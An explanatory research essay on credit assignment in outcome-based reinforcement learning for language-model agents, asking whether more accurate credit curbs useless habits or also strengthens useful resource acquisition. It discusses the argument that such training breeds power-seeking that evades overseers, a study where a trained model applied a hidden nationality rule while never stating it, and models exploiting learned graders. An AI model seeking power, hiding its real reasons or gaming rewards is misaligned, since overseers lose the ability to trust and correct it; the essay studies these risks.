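# Credit assignment in outcome-based training: does greater accuracy curb useful resource acquisition or only useless habits?

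## Outcome rewards, credit and the two kinds of setup action

Credit assignment in reinforcement learning determines how strongly training should reinforce or discourage each action in an attempt at a task, given the reward the attempt earned. It has become a practical problem for developers who train AI agents on long tasks and reward them only for the final result. Such training can reinforce useless actions that happened to come before a success, as well as actions that helped, some of which gain resources, access or influence. More accurate credit assignment should make the useless actions rarer. Its effect on resource acquisition matters for a well-known argument that outcome-based training will produce AI systems that seek power.

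### Policies, episodes and rewards

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the credit assignment problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who raised it in 1961, and sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser or a folder of code. Each action changes the environment, and from time to time the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase expected reward. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to the final reward.

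What counts as one action for a language model depends on the task. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) separates two settings. When a model answers a mathematics question, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the situation is the question plus the text so far. When a model works as an agent, an action is a whole turn, in which the model writes something or uses a tool and the environment responds. Zhang says these agent episodes usually last from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

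In outcome-based training, the reward depends on the result of an episode, not on how the agent reached it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model this way. The developers took a pretrained model and rewarded it when its final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or its code passed a set of tests. A further reward for format only required the model to put its reasoning between set markers, and no part of the reward judged the reasoning itself. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers decided against using neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

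Checking only the result takes little work and is fairly hard to fool, but a single number at the end of an episode gives little information about which steps produced it.

### The policy-gradient update

The algorithms that made reinforcement learning popular for language models belong to the policy-gradient family. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the general shape of their update. Summed over an episode, it is:

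Δθ ∝ Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ is the network's parameters and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action aₜ, which the agent took at step t in situation sₜ. Moving the parameters in the direction of the gradient ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes that action more likely. If the credit, cₜ, is positive, the update makes the action more likely in that situation and in others that the network treats as similar. If it is negative, the update makes the action less likely. A policy takes its common actions more often than its rare ones, so training updates the common ones more often. The gradient of the logarithm corrects for this by dividing by the action's probability.

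Lambert derives the formula from the policy's expected reward. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. Developers can therefore improve a policy without a model of how the environment works. They can also run the update without knowing why an episode succeeded, and any such knowledge can affect the update only through the credit.

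The simplest method credits every action with the episode's reward. If success earns 1 and failure 0, successful episodes reinforce every action in them and failed ones change nothing. This raises expected reward on average, but the updates vary a great deal between batches of episodes. To reduce this variation, developers subtract a baseline, the expected reward, from the actual reward before they credit the actions. Lambert shows that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the gradient of the log-probability, averaged over the policy's own choices, is zero, and so is any constant multiple of it.

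A finer choice is the advantage of each action, which is the expected reward after taking that action in a situation minus the policy's average expected reward in that situation. Calculating it requires estimating how well the episode is going at every step. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second neural network to make those estimates. For language models, that network is usually about as large as the policy.

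### One score for a whole episode

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network to save memory and computation. The paper also notes that it is hard to train a network to make accurate estimates at every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. In GRPO, the policy attempts the same task many times, 64 in that paper and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, which serves as the baseline, from the reward of each attempt, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token of the attempt. This is trajectory-level credit, in which every action in an episode receives the same credit, based only on the final reward. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, every credit is zero and the outcome rewards from that group do not change the policy.

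Papers on GRPO call this number an "advantage", which can be confusing. It measures how one attempt compared with other attempts at the same task, and GRPO assigns it to every action in the attempt, whatever that action's own advantage was.

Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks that the policy almost always or almost never solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division for that reason. Omitting it also simplifies the arithmetic.

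GRPO remains in use at the largest scale. DeepSeek used it to train separate specialist models for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), then merged them by distillation, training a single model to match their outputs. Researchers who train agents often start from GRPO too. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, Meta, 2026) describes sparse outcome rewards as the common way to train language-model agents, and points out that standard GRPO then gives every turn the same score. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also objects that a shared score cannot separate the steps that contributed to success from those that did not. The problem gets worse as episodes get longer. In Zhang's example, one wrong tool call at turn 3 of a failed episode receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that followed it.

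Much current research tries to assign credit more accurately. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that change how a learning signal from the outcome reaches individual actions. Yin and colleagues propose one in which the model cites the earlier turns it considers important, and the algorithm adjusts their credit by comparing successful with failed attempts. On a benchmark of multi-step search questions, it beat the strongest rival training method by 8.5 percentage points with a smaller model and 5.6 with a larger one. Gains of that size give developers a reason to want more accurate credit, regardless of its effect on safety.

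### A status note and extra computing power

A small example with invented numbers shows what trajectory-level credit does. An agent earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds at a task and 0 if it fails. Before the main work, it may write a status note and may obtain extra computing power, each independently with probability 0.5. The note has no effect on the result, while the computing power raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7. Both are setup actions, meaning early actions that earn no reward themselves and could matter only through what they make possible later.

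Half of all episodes have a 0.5 chance of success and the other half a 0.7 chance, so the average is 0.6. In 400 episodes one would expect roughly these results:

| Status note | Extra computing power | Episodes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 100 | 70 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 70 |
| No | No | 100 | 50 |

The baseline is the average, 0.6. In a successful episode every action therefore gets a credit of 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, and in a failed episode every action gets 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. (Standard GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, about 0.49, which turns these figures into roughly +0.82 and −1.22. It would treat the note and the computing power alike all the same.)

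Suppose the agent wrote the note, obtained the computing power and succeeded. Both actions get +0.4, and the update makes both more likely. The size of the increase depends on the network, but a simple policy gives an idea of it. Suppose one parameter sets the probability of writing the note through a logistic function. At a probability of one half, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for writing the note and −0.5 for leaving it out. A success with the note then moves the parameter by 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2, times the learning rate, and a failure with the note moves it by −0.3. A success without the note moves it by −0.2, and a failure without it by +0.3. If a second parameter of the same kind controlled the computing power, it would move by the same amount as the first in any episode where the agent took both actions.

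The reward from one episode therefore gives no reason to treat the note differently from the computing power. The difference appears only across many episodes. The agent succeeds in 120 of 200 episodes with the note and 120 of 200 without it, but in 140 of 200 with the computing power and 100 of 200 without it. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) explains more generally that policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that precede a reward, whether or not those actions affected it. With unlimited data these methods still reach the best policy, but this may take a long time.

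### Incidental habits and instrumental acquisition

Alipov and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a baseball player who wonders whether to credit a win to the morning's breakfast, the practice beforehand or a pair of lucky socks. Their example of a useful setup action comes from the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the player must pick up a diver and surface to refill the oxygen tanks. The extra oxygen lets the player stay underwater longer and score points later.

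An incidental habit is an action that training has made more likely even though it does not raise the odds of success. Writing the status note would become an incidental habit if training made the agent do it more often. Instrumental acquisition is gaining resources, access, information or influence that raise the odds of success, as the extra computing power does.

Whether a setup action is instrumental or incidental depends only on whether it helps the agent succeed, however alarming or harmless it looks. An agent that requests administrator rights at the start of every task, when ordinary rights would have done just as well, has an incidental habit, even if the request looks alarming in a log. An agent that quietly copies a list of file locations it will need forty steps later has made an instrumental acquisition. An action's effect on success also depends on the tasks and on what the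 agent does next, since extra computing power doesn't help an agent that never uses it.

Neither term implies misconduct. An agent that rents computing power within its budget may be doing just what its operators hoped. Power-seeking is a broader, general tendency to gain or keep more ability to affect outcomes than the people in charge intend.

### The argument about power-seeking

The argument that outcome-based training reinforces power-seeking begins with convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which are useful for a wide range of final goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this for idealised agents. In environments with certain symmetries, including many where the agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. *Will artificial agents pursue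 power by default?* (2025) cautions that such theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and circumstances. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, apply the idea to training. Many real tasks require resources, so training across many tasks could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. Punishing the behaviour may not solve the problem, because seeking power often leads to results that earn reward, and overseers who penalise only what they notice could end up rewarding the discreet forms. According to this argument, a policy trained this way for long enough may seek power in general.

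Ngo and colleagues classify the resource example under "spurious correlations" between reward and features of the environment. The label fits the designers' intentions, since they wanted the task done, not an agent that values resources. But when a task requires resources, getting them is part of why the agent succeeds, so the correlation is not spurious in the causal sense, and credit assignment that tracked causes would keep reinforcing resource acquisition.

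More accurate credit could therefore weaken the argument, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. If the argument depends on agents learning to acquire resources by accident, in episodes where the resources made no difference, better credit should weaken it. If it depends on acquisitions that do help, better credit could strengthen it by reinforcing them sooner and more reliably. But ordinary training may already reinforce those acquisitions just as much on average. Accurate credit would then change little, and the argument would depend on whether behaviour learned on one set of tasks carries over to others.

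## How training on outcomes reinforces useless actions

A useless action comes before failures as well as successes, so outcome rewards do not favour it on average. The status note in the example, with its 60% success rate, receives an average credit of 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Omitting the note also averages zero, while acquiring the extra computing power averages 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = +0.1. If training followed these averages exactly, the agent would keep writing the note half the time and no habit would form. In practice, several things can still change the probability of writing the note.

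### Sources of drift

Training works from small samples. Suppose a group contains 16 attempts, eight with the note and eight without. The two halves succeed equally often only about one time in five. Otherwise, one half does better by luck, and the update makes the note more likely if that half included it and less likely if it didn't. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of GRPO, compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant becomes common or rare by chance. The typical size of these random changes is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the number of attempts in a group, so going from 16 attempts to 64 halves it. The changes also shrink as a probability approaches 0 or 1. A note that has become almost certain by chance therefore tends to stay that way, since the outcome reward doesn't make it less likely. Over many training runs, however, chance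 should make the note rarer about as often as it makes it more common.

Training can change a model's accuracy even when its rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites a case in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by 21.4 percentage points on one benchmark. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2, copies saved at different stages of its original training. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, average accuracy on arithmetic problems over 16 runs rose by 2.9 points for the earlier checkpoint and 13.7 for the later one. Individual runs varied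 far more, and in one the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80%. These experiments measured accuracy, not useless habits, but they suggest that the effect of random rewards depends heavily on what the model was already disposed to do.

Part of the effect may come from clipping, which limits how far one PPO or GRPO update can change an action's probability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a suspected bias in which clipping leaves more room to raise the probability of actions that are already likely. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that clipping makes models more predictable even under random rewards. If this bias exists, clipping alone could make a useless action that is already common more common. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because other researchers consider the bias too small to carry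 a signal.

In the example, the note also had its own parameter. A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so reinforcing one response changes the probability of others. *AEM* (2026), a paper on training agents, expresses the overlap between two responses as the inner product of their gradients. If the network produces status notes in much the same way as useful written plans, reinforcing the plans will make notes more common too. Exact credit would not prevent this, because it would still reinforce the useful plans.

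An action can also become a habit while it is still useful. Suppose writing a note prompts the agent to think about resources, so that it obtains computing power in 80% of episodes with a note and 20% of those without. If it then succeeds 66% of the time with the note and 54% without, the note's average credit is 0.66 × 0.4 − 0.34 × 0.6 = +0.06, so training makes notes more common. Later the agent may learn to obtain computing power every time. The note's average credit then returns to zero, but the agent has no reason to stop writing it. If the agent instead obtained computing power first and tended to write a note afterwards, the correlation would not reinforce the note on average, because leaving it out at that point would earn just as much.

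### Needless web searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a useless habit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer questions with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching helps, and 500 mathematical ones, for which running code helps. They used GRPO with eight attempts per question and rewarded only correct final answers.

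In each training run, the researchers added a cue to every question of one type. Three cues suggested searching: a label that looked like a web-index source, a reference tag, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, suggested code. No cue affected whether the agent needed a tool. After training on factual questions with a search cue, the agent answered mathematics questions with and without the same cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent searched the web.

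| Cue | Test set | With cue | Without cue | Difference (points) | Difference after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 | 0.0 |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 | 0.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 | +0.1 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| Answer-tag instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 | +0.3 |
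| Answer-tag instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 | 0.0 |

Agents trained without a cue showed differences of less than 2 points. The searches did little to improve accuracy, and sometimes they hardly reduced it either. With the web-index label, the agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 84.4% without it, so rewarding correct answers gave the agent hardly any reason to stop searching. With the answer-tag instruction, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 12 points. The searches alone can't explain this drop, because the agent searched on fewer than 10% of the questions.

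Code cues on the mathematics questions had no comparable effect. On factual questions, they changed the use of Python by at most about 5 points, about as much as in agents that had never trained with a cue. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a cue can become attached to a tool only once the agent uses that tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. When they swapped the cues, code cues on factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, so a strong habit required both a cue that already suggested searching and a task that the agent could learn.

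These needless searches came from a habit the agent learned where searching helped, not from chance rewards. In the main runs, the cue appeared only on factual questions, and the agent carried its association with searching over to mathematics. Even exact credit would have reinforced the helpful searches. A more varied training set had a large effect. When the researchers also put the answer-tag instruction on some mathematics questions, the habit persisted as long as at least 80% of the questions with the cue were factual, and almost disappeared at 70%. That threshold may not hold elsewhere, because each condition had only one training run of 30 steps.

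A penalty removed the habit. A second model, GPT-5 Nano, used the question and each tool call to assess whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, so a correct answer received 0.5 instead of 1 after one needless search and 0 after two. The cue's effect fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

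This penalty is extra supervision, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of dividing the outcome reward more finely. The paper's formula includes the penalties in the total reward for the attempt. Dividing the original reward exactly would give a harmless but useless search about zero credit, so training would stop reinforcing it without discouraging it. The penalty makes the credit negative, based on a judgement about whether the search was necessary, which the outcome does not contain. It can also discourage actions that help a little, since the judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary.

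### Reasoning left over from training

The text that a model writes before its answer is harder to assess than a web search. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post from April 2025, argues that much of this text is left over from earlier training. Some patterns spread because they once accompanied correct answers. When the model can reach the answer directly, these patterns no longer affect the reward, so training on outcomes does not specifically discourage them.

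The post's main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a 2025 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write its reasoning and then approve or reject loan applications from invented people. In the main version, the reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule the instructions did not mention. After training, the model followed the rule for 99.5% of 2,000 new applicants but never gave nationality as a reason. It wrote about income, age and employment, and called the same $1,090 shortfall minor for a Canadian and risky for an otherwise identical American.

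For the blog post, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately, without reasoning first. Accuracy fell to 73.6% under the original instructions, which still asked for reasoning, and to 81.3% under instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The post concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

That conclusion seems too strong. The model's error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 19%. Half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model lost between a third and a half of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format probably explains some of this loss, since changing the instructions recovered almost 8 points, and it may explain all of it. But as long as the model answered less accurately without the text, writing the text raised the odds of reward and so doesn't fit the definition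 of an incidental habit. A fairer test would give the model some further training in answering directly, because the rule is simple enough to apply without writing anything down.

Arditi and colleagues also found evidence that the reasoning text affected the model's recommendations. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its earlier text and not the altered application. One commenter suggested that the model had settled on an answer before it started writing and that the text merely stored that answer in a convenient form. On this view, longer or more varied training would gradually remove the model's reliance on the text. In follow-up tests, 75% of recommendations stayed the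 same when the model could add to the old reasoning, but only about 37% did when the researchers deleted the second half and let the model write a new ending. Whichever account is right, the remarks about income and retirement influenced the answer even though they had no bearing on the rule.

The study better supports the post's account of how such text spreads. The researchers tried other rules, based on attributes such as gender, education and income, and measured how often the untrained model reached a correct answer when its reasoning used an attribute. Training tended to make that reasoning more common if it had been associated with correct answers, and rarer if it had been associated with wrong ones. The changes were modest, and the researchers describe the study as preliminary.

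A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* objected that a length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer responses, would remove most useless text. They added that the post's other examples involved either unfamiliar inputs or training that also judged the reasoning. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but replied that it would be a form of process supervision and might push models to hide reasoning in fewer words.

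The status note example supports the objection. The note has no effect on expected reward by itself, so a penalty of 0.02 for writing it would make it a net loss. Training should then eventually remove it, though with rewards this noisy that could take many episodes. The same penalty for obtaining computing power would still leave 0.18 of its benefit of 0.2, so a small penalty can remove a useless action while barely affecting a useful acquisition. Real length penalties are less precise. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy in mathematics and programming was highest at intermediate lengths, so a strong penalty also removes helpful text. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, which tested a length penalty on the small model Qwen3-4B, reports more laziness and more shortcuts but no critically bad effects.

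### Pigeons and a game-playing agent

The idea that accidental rewards create habits is much older than language models. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* described eight hungry pigeons that received food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six developed distinct rituals. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner proposed that food happened to arrive during some movement and the bird then repeated that movement, so the next food was likely to arrive during it too.

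Later experiments cast doubt on this. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, review two that recorded the birds' behaviour more systematically. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) found that pigeons circled and moved about in the middle of the interval, then turned to the feeder and pecked around it as the food came due. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) saw different birds develop similar movements, which resembled the way pigeons search for food in a field. Pigeons that had learned to peck a key for food also tended to peck it less once food came whether or not they pecked. Ingvarsson and Fernandez conclude that the evidence does not support accidental reinforcement as the explanation. Most of the behaviour seems to have come from how pigeons naturally look for food. The needless searches similarly depended on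 cues that already suggested searching.

Game-playing agents came closer to what Skinner had in mind. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained five agents on a game in which a player can give points to a banker and get more back after a delay. One banker took 3 points and returned 5 after 30 time steps. All five agents learned to invest with this banker, run to a far corner, wait there for the payout, then run back and invest again. Some always went to the top corner and others to the bottom. The corner had no effect on the payment, but the run took about as long as the delay, so the agents kept receiving points soon after they arrived. The researchers suspect that an agent first wandered there by chance. Unlike the status note, the trip was harmful, because an agent that waited beside the banker could have reinvested sooner. Credit based on the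 effect of each action would therefore have discouraged the trip.

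## What it means to credit an action for its causal effect

An action has a causal effect on success if the agent's chances would have been different without it. Researchers have proposed several comparisons for measuring that effect. They differ in what they assume the agent did instead and in how much of the original episode they keep.

### The advantage

The advantage compares averages:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

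In this formula, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average expected reward across the actions the policy might take in s. In the example, V is 0.6 when the agent decides whether to take the extra computing power. Taking it leads to success 70% of the time, so that action has an advantage of 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1. Declining it has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Writing the status note and omitting it both leave the chance of success at 0.6, so both have an advantage of zero.

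An action's credit is measured against the policy's usual behaviour, so an action earns less credit as the policy takes it more often. If the agent took the computing power in 90% of episodes, V would be 0.68. Taking it would then have an advantage of only +0.02, and declining it −0.18. An agent that always took it would get zero credit for doing so, just as it does for the note. Declining the computing power would still earn −0.2, however, while leaving out the note would earn zero.

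### Looking back from the result

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) takes the probability that the agent chose an action, given how the episode turned out, and divides it by the policy's ordinary probability of choosing that action. The agent in the example succeeds in 240 of 400 episodes. It had the computing power in 140 of those successes, or 58.3%, compared with 50% of all episodes, so the ratio is 1.167. It had written the note in 120 of the successes, or 50%, the same share as in all episodes, so the ratio is 1. Alipov and colleagues write that the method therefore changes the probability only of actions that affect the chance of reaching a reward.

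By Bayes' rule, the same ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the overall chance, here 0.7 / 0.6. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, subtract one and call the result the contribution coefficient:

w = P(success | action) / P(success) − 1

The coefficient is about +0.167 for taking the computing power, −0.167 for declining it and 0 for the note. Multiplying the first coefficient by the reward and averaging over all episodes gives the advantage again, since 0.6 × 0.167 = 0.1. COCOA applies the coefficients to every available action, including those the agent did not take. A success without the computing power therefore still makes the agent more likely to take it next time.

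The calculation above uses the probability that the agent took an action, given the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed using the probability given a later situation, which Meulemans and colleagues show can go wrong. Suppose the note is still in the project folder at the end of the episode. The agent must then have written it, so the hindsight probability is 100%, twice the usual 50%. The note therefore appears to have contributed to the success, as does any other action that left a trace. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, this version is identical to the simplest policy-gradient method. The credit is still right on average, but it is as noisy as before. Language-model agents come close to this case if the situation includes their whole transcript, because the transcript contains every earlier action. COCOA avoids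 the problem by using the probability given the reward, or given just enough detail to predict the reward.

Harutyunyan and colleagues use a version of looking back from the reward that credits only the action taken. This version has its own weakness, because it requires every action to have some chance of leading to each possible result. If the agent could never succeed without the computing power, every episode in which it declined would receive zero reward and therefore zero credit, even though declining had removed its chance of success. Taking the computing power would still receive the right credit.

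### Replaying an episode

An average effect of +0.1 does not show whether the computing power made the difference in a particular episode, since the agent might have succeeded without it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, address this by replaying episodes with some actions replaced. The replacements come from a baseline policy, which in their training is the agent's current policy. The replay keeps the other original actions and the original luck until it reaches a situation that differs from the original episode. It then draws new actions from the current policy, and new luck. The effect of the replaced actions is the original reward minus the replayed reward.

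An action's effect can depend on the agent's other actions. Picking up a key has little effect on reward if the agent never goes to the door, so the measured effect depends on which other actions the replay replaces. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, handles this by averaging an action's added effect over all combinations of the other actions. The credits in an episode then add up to the difference between the original reward and the reward when every action is replaced.

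In the example, suppose the main work is a single chance event, and the agent took the computing power and succeeded. Half the time, the replacement decision is the same, and the replay succeeds as before. Otherwise the agent declines, and the outcome is redrawn with a 50% chance of success. The replay therefore succeeds 75% of the time on average, so taking the computing power receives a credit of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. If the original episode failed, the credit is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Since the agent succeeds 70% of the time when it takes the computing power, the average credit is 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 0.25 = +0.1, the same as the advantage.

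The note receives zero credit in every episode if it leaves no trace in the situation. If it does leave a trace, a replay without the note counts as a different situation, so its luck is drawn again. The note can then receive credit or blame for that luck in a single episode, although its credit still averages zero across episodes.

Li and colleagues set four requirements for causal credit. Causal admissibility requires that an action receive zero credit if it did not cause the reward, and causal power requires that it receive some credit if it did. Causal effect scaling requires that actions with larger effects receive more credit. Causal normality requires that an action receive more credit when the alternatives against which it made a difference are more probable under the baseline policy.

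Admissibility and power together imply that accurate credit removes useless habits but preserves useful acquisitions. Admissibility removes the credit that the status note gets by luck, while power requires that acquiring the computing power still receive credit. Effect scaling also requires that the acquisitions that help most receive the most credit. All four requirements concern an action's effect on reward, and none depends on whether the developers wanted the agent to have the resource.

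Li and colleagues' proof that Shapley credit satisfies causal power has a gap. They show that an action with an effect must make a difference in at least one combination of the other actions, but the Shapley value averages over all combinations. An acquisition that helps in some combinations and hurts equally in others could therefore still receive zero credit. Redundant resources cause a related difficulty.

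### Why the best policy stays the same

Li and colleagues also prove that replacing the reward with Shapley credits preserves the optimal policy, assuming that chance events are independent across steps and situations. They argue that this assumption constrains how an environment is modeled without excluding any environments from the theorem. The total credit for an episode is its original reward minus the reward of a replay in which every action is new. The replay's reward does not depend on the actions the agent originally chose, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the average update.

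The argument requires the baseline policy to stay fixed during each update. If it changed along with the agent's policy, original and replayed episodes would have the same expected reward. The total credit would then average zero for every policy, so there would be nothing to maximise.

The proof also covers an episode's total credit, not each action's share. With the agent's current policy as the baseline, a later action's average share can be smaller than its advantage, because in some replays an earlier replacement has taken the agent elsewhere and the original action no longer applies. The share still has the same sign as the advantage. In an idealised setting where the agent can learn a separate response to each situation, this scaling does not change which actions are best, so if the best policy for the original reward includes acquiring computing power, the best policy under causal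 credit does too.

### The same average with less noise

Trajectory-level credit for the computing power also averages +0.1, the same as its advantage. The table compares the methods.

| Type of credit | Computing power, after success | Computing power, after failure | Computing power, average | Note, after success | Note, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level | +0.40 | −0.60 | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
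| Hindsight, from the reward | +0.14 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual Shapley | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact advantage | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

Trajectory-level credit agrees with the advantage on average because the average reward after an action in a given situation is, by definition, Q(s, a). Subtracting a baseline b leaves Q(s, a) − b, which is the advantage if b equals V(s). If b has another value, the result differs from the advantage by the same amount for every action in that situation, and this difference drops out of the average update, as any baseline does. GRPO includes the attempt's own reward in its group average, which shrinks the average credit for every action by the same factor, to 15/16 of its value in a group of 16.

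More accurate credit therefore reduces noise here without changing the training objective. Exact credit gives the note zero in every episode, which removes the drift caused by small samples. Taking the computing power receives the same reinforcement on average as before, but with less noise the agent may need fewer episodes to learn to do it.

### When the average changes

Common training methods also include features that change the average credit itself. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for every step between the action and the reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe it as a rule of thumb that credits actions for being close in time to the reward but ignores long-term effects. If the agent obtains the computing power 100 steps before the end, a factor of 0.99 reduces its average credit from +0.1 to about +0.037. Suppose obtaining it also lowers the reward by 0.05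 immediately, and the final reward comes 200 steps later. The benefit of 0.2 then shrinks to about 0.027, which is less than the immediate loss, so training would discourage an acquisition that undiscounted credit would reinforce. In such a case, more accurate credit makes acquisition more likely. Standard GRPO doesn't have this bias against delayed benefits.

Mistaken value estimates can shift the average in either direction. Suppose PPO's second network cannot detect whether the agent has the extra computing power, so it predicts an expected reward of 0.6 either way. A method that uses this prediction in place of the final result will give the computing power no credit. If the network instead predicts 0.65 after a status note, the note will receive +0.05 credit each time until further training corrects the prediction. Harutyunyan and colleagues warn that such methods can stay biased permanently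 when the agent cannot observe its whole situation.

Normalisation matters mainly when an agent trains on many tasks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)) when rewards are 0 or 1 and p is the success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then optimises a rescaled success rate that rises whenever the real one does. On a single task, this does not change which policy is best. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the rescaled quantity is 2 arcsin √p when groups are large. This curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy tasks.

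That weighting can lead training to favour a habit that lowers average success. Suppose a habit of acquiring resources raises success on a hard task from 2% to 4% but lowers it on a medium task from 50% to 45%. If the two tasks are equally common, average success falls by 1.5 percentage points. But on GRPO's scale, the hard task gains about 0.12 and the medium one loses about 0.10, so training favours the habit. Dr. GRPO omits the division and would discourage it.

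Normalisation can also distort credit within a task when rewards take more than two values. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict uncertain events and earn more reward for giving higher probability to the actual outcome. GRPO overestimated the advantage of overconfident predictions when it divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, but its estimates were approximately unbiased without that division.

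### Approximations for language-model agents

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language-model agent, because the number of possible messages is enormous and each alternative could lead to a different episode. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, distinguishes between evaluating an alternative message by predicting its value and by executing it.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents TWICE, a method that replaces one turn of a finished episode and reruns the rest with the same randomness. A language model uses random numbers to choose each token. TWICE labels these numbers by turn, line and position, so the second run can reuse them even if the new turn differs in length from the original.

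In the example, we can compare an episode in which the agent took the computing power with one in which it declined. If luck is drawn separately for each episode, the first succeeds and the second fails 35% of the time, and the reverse happens 15% of the time. If both episodes have the same luck and the computing power never turns a success into a failure, the first does better 20% of the time and the second never does. The average difference is 0.2 either way, but with shared luck, no comparison makes the computing power look harmful.

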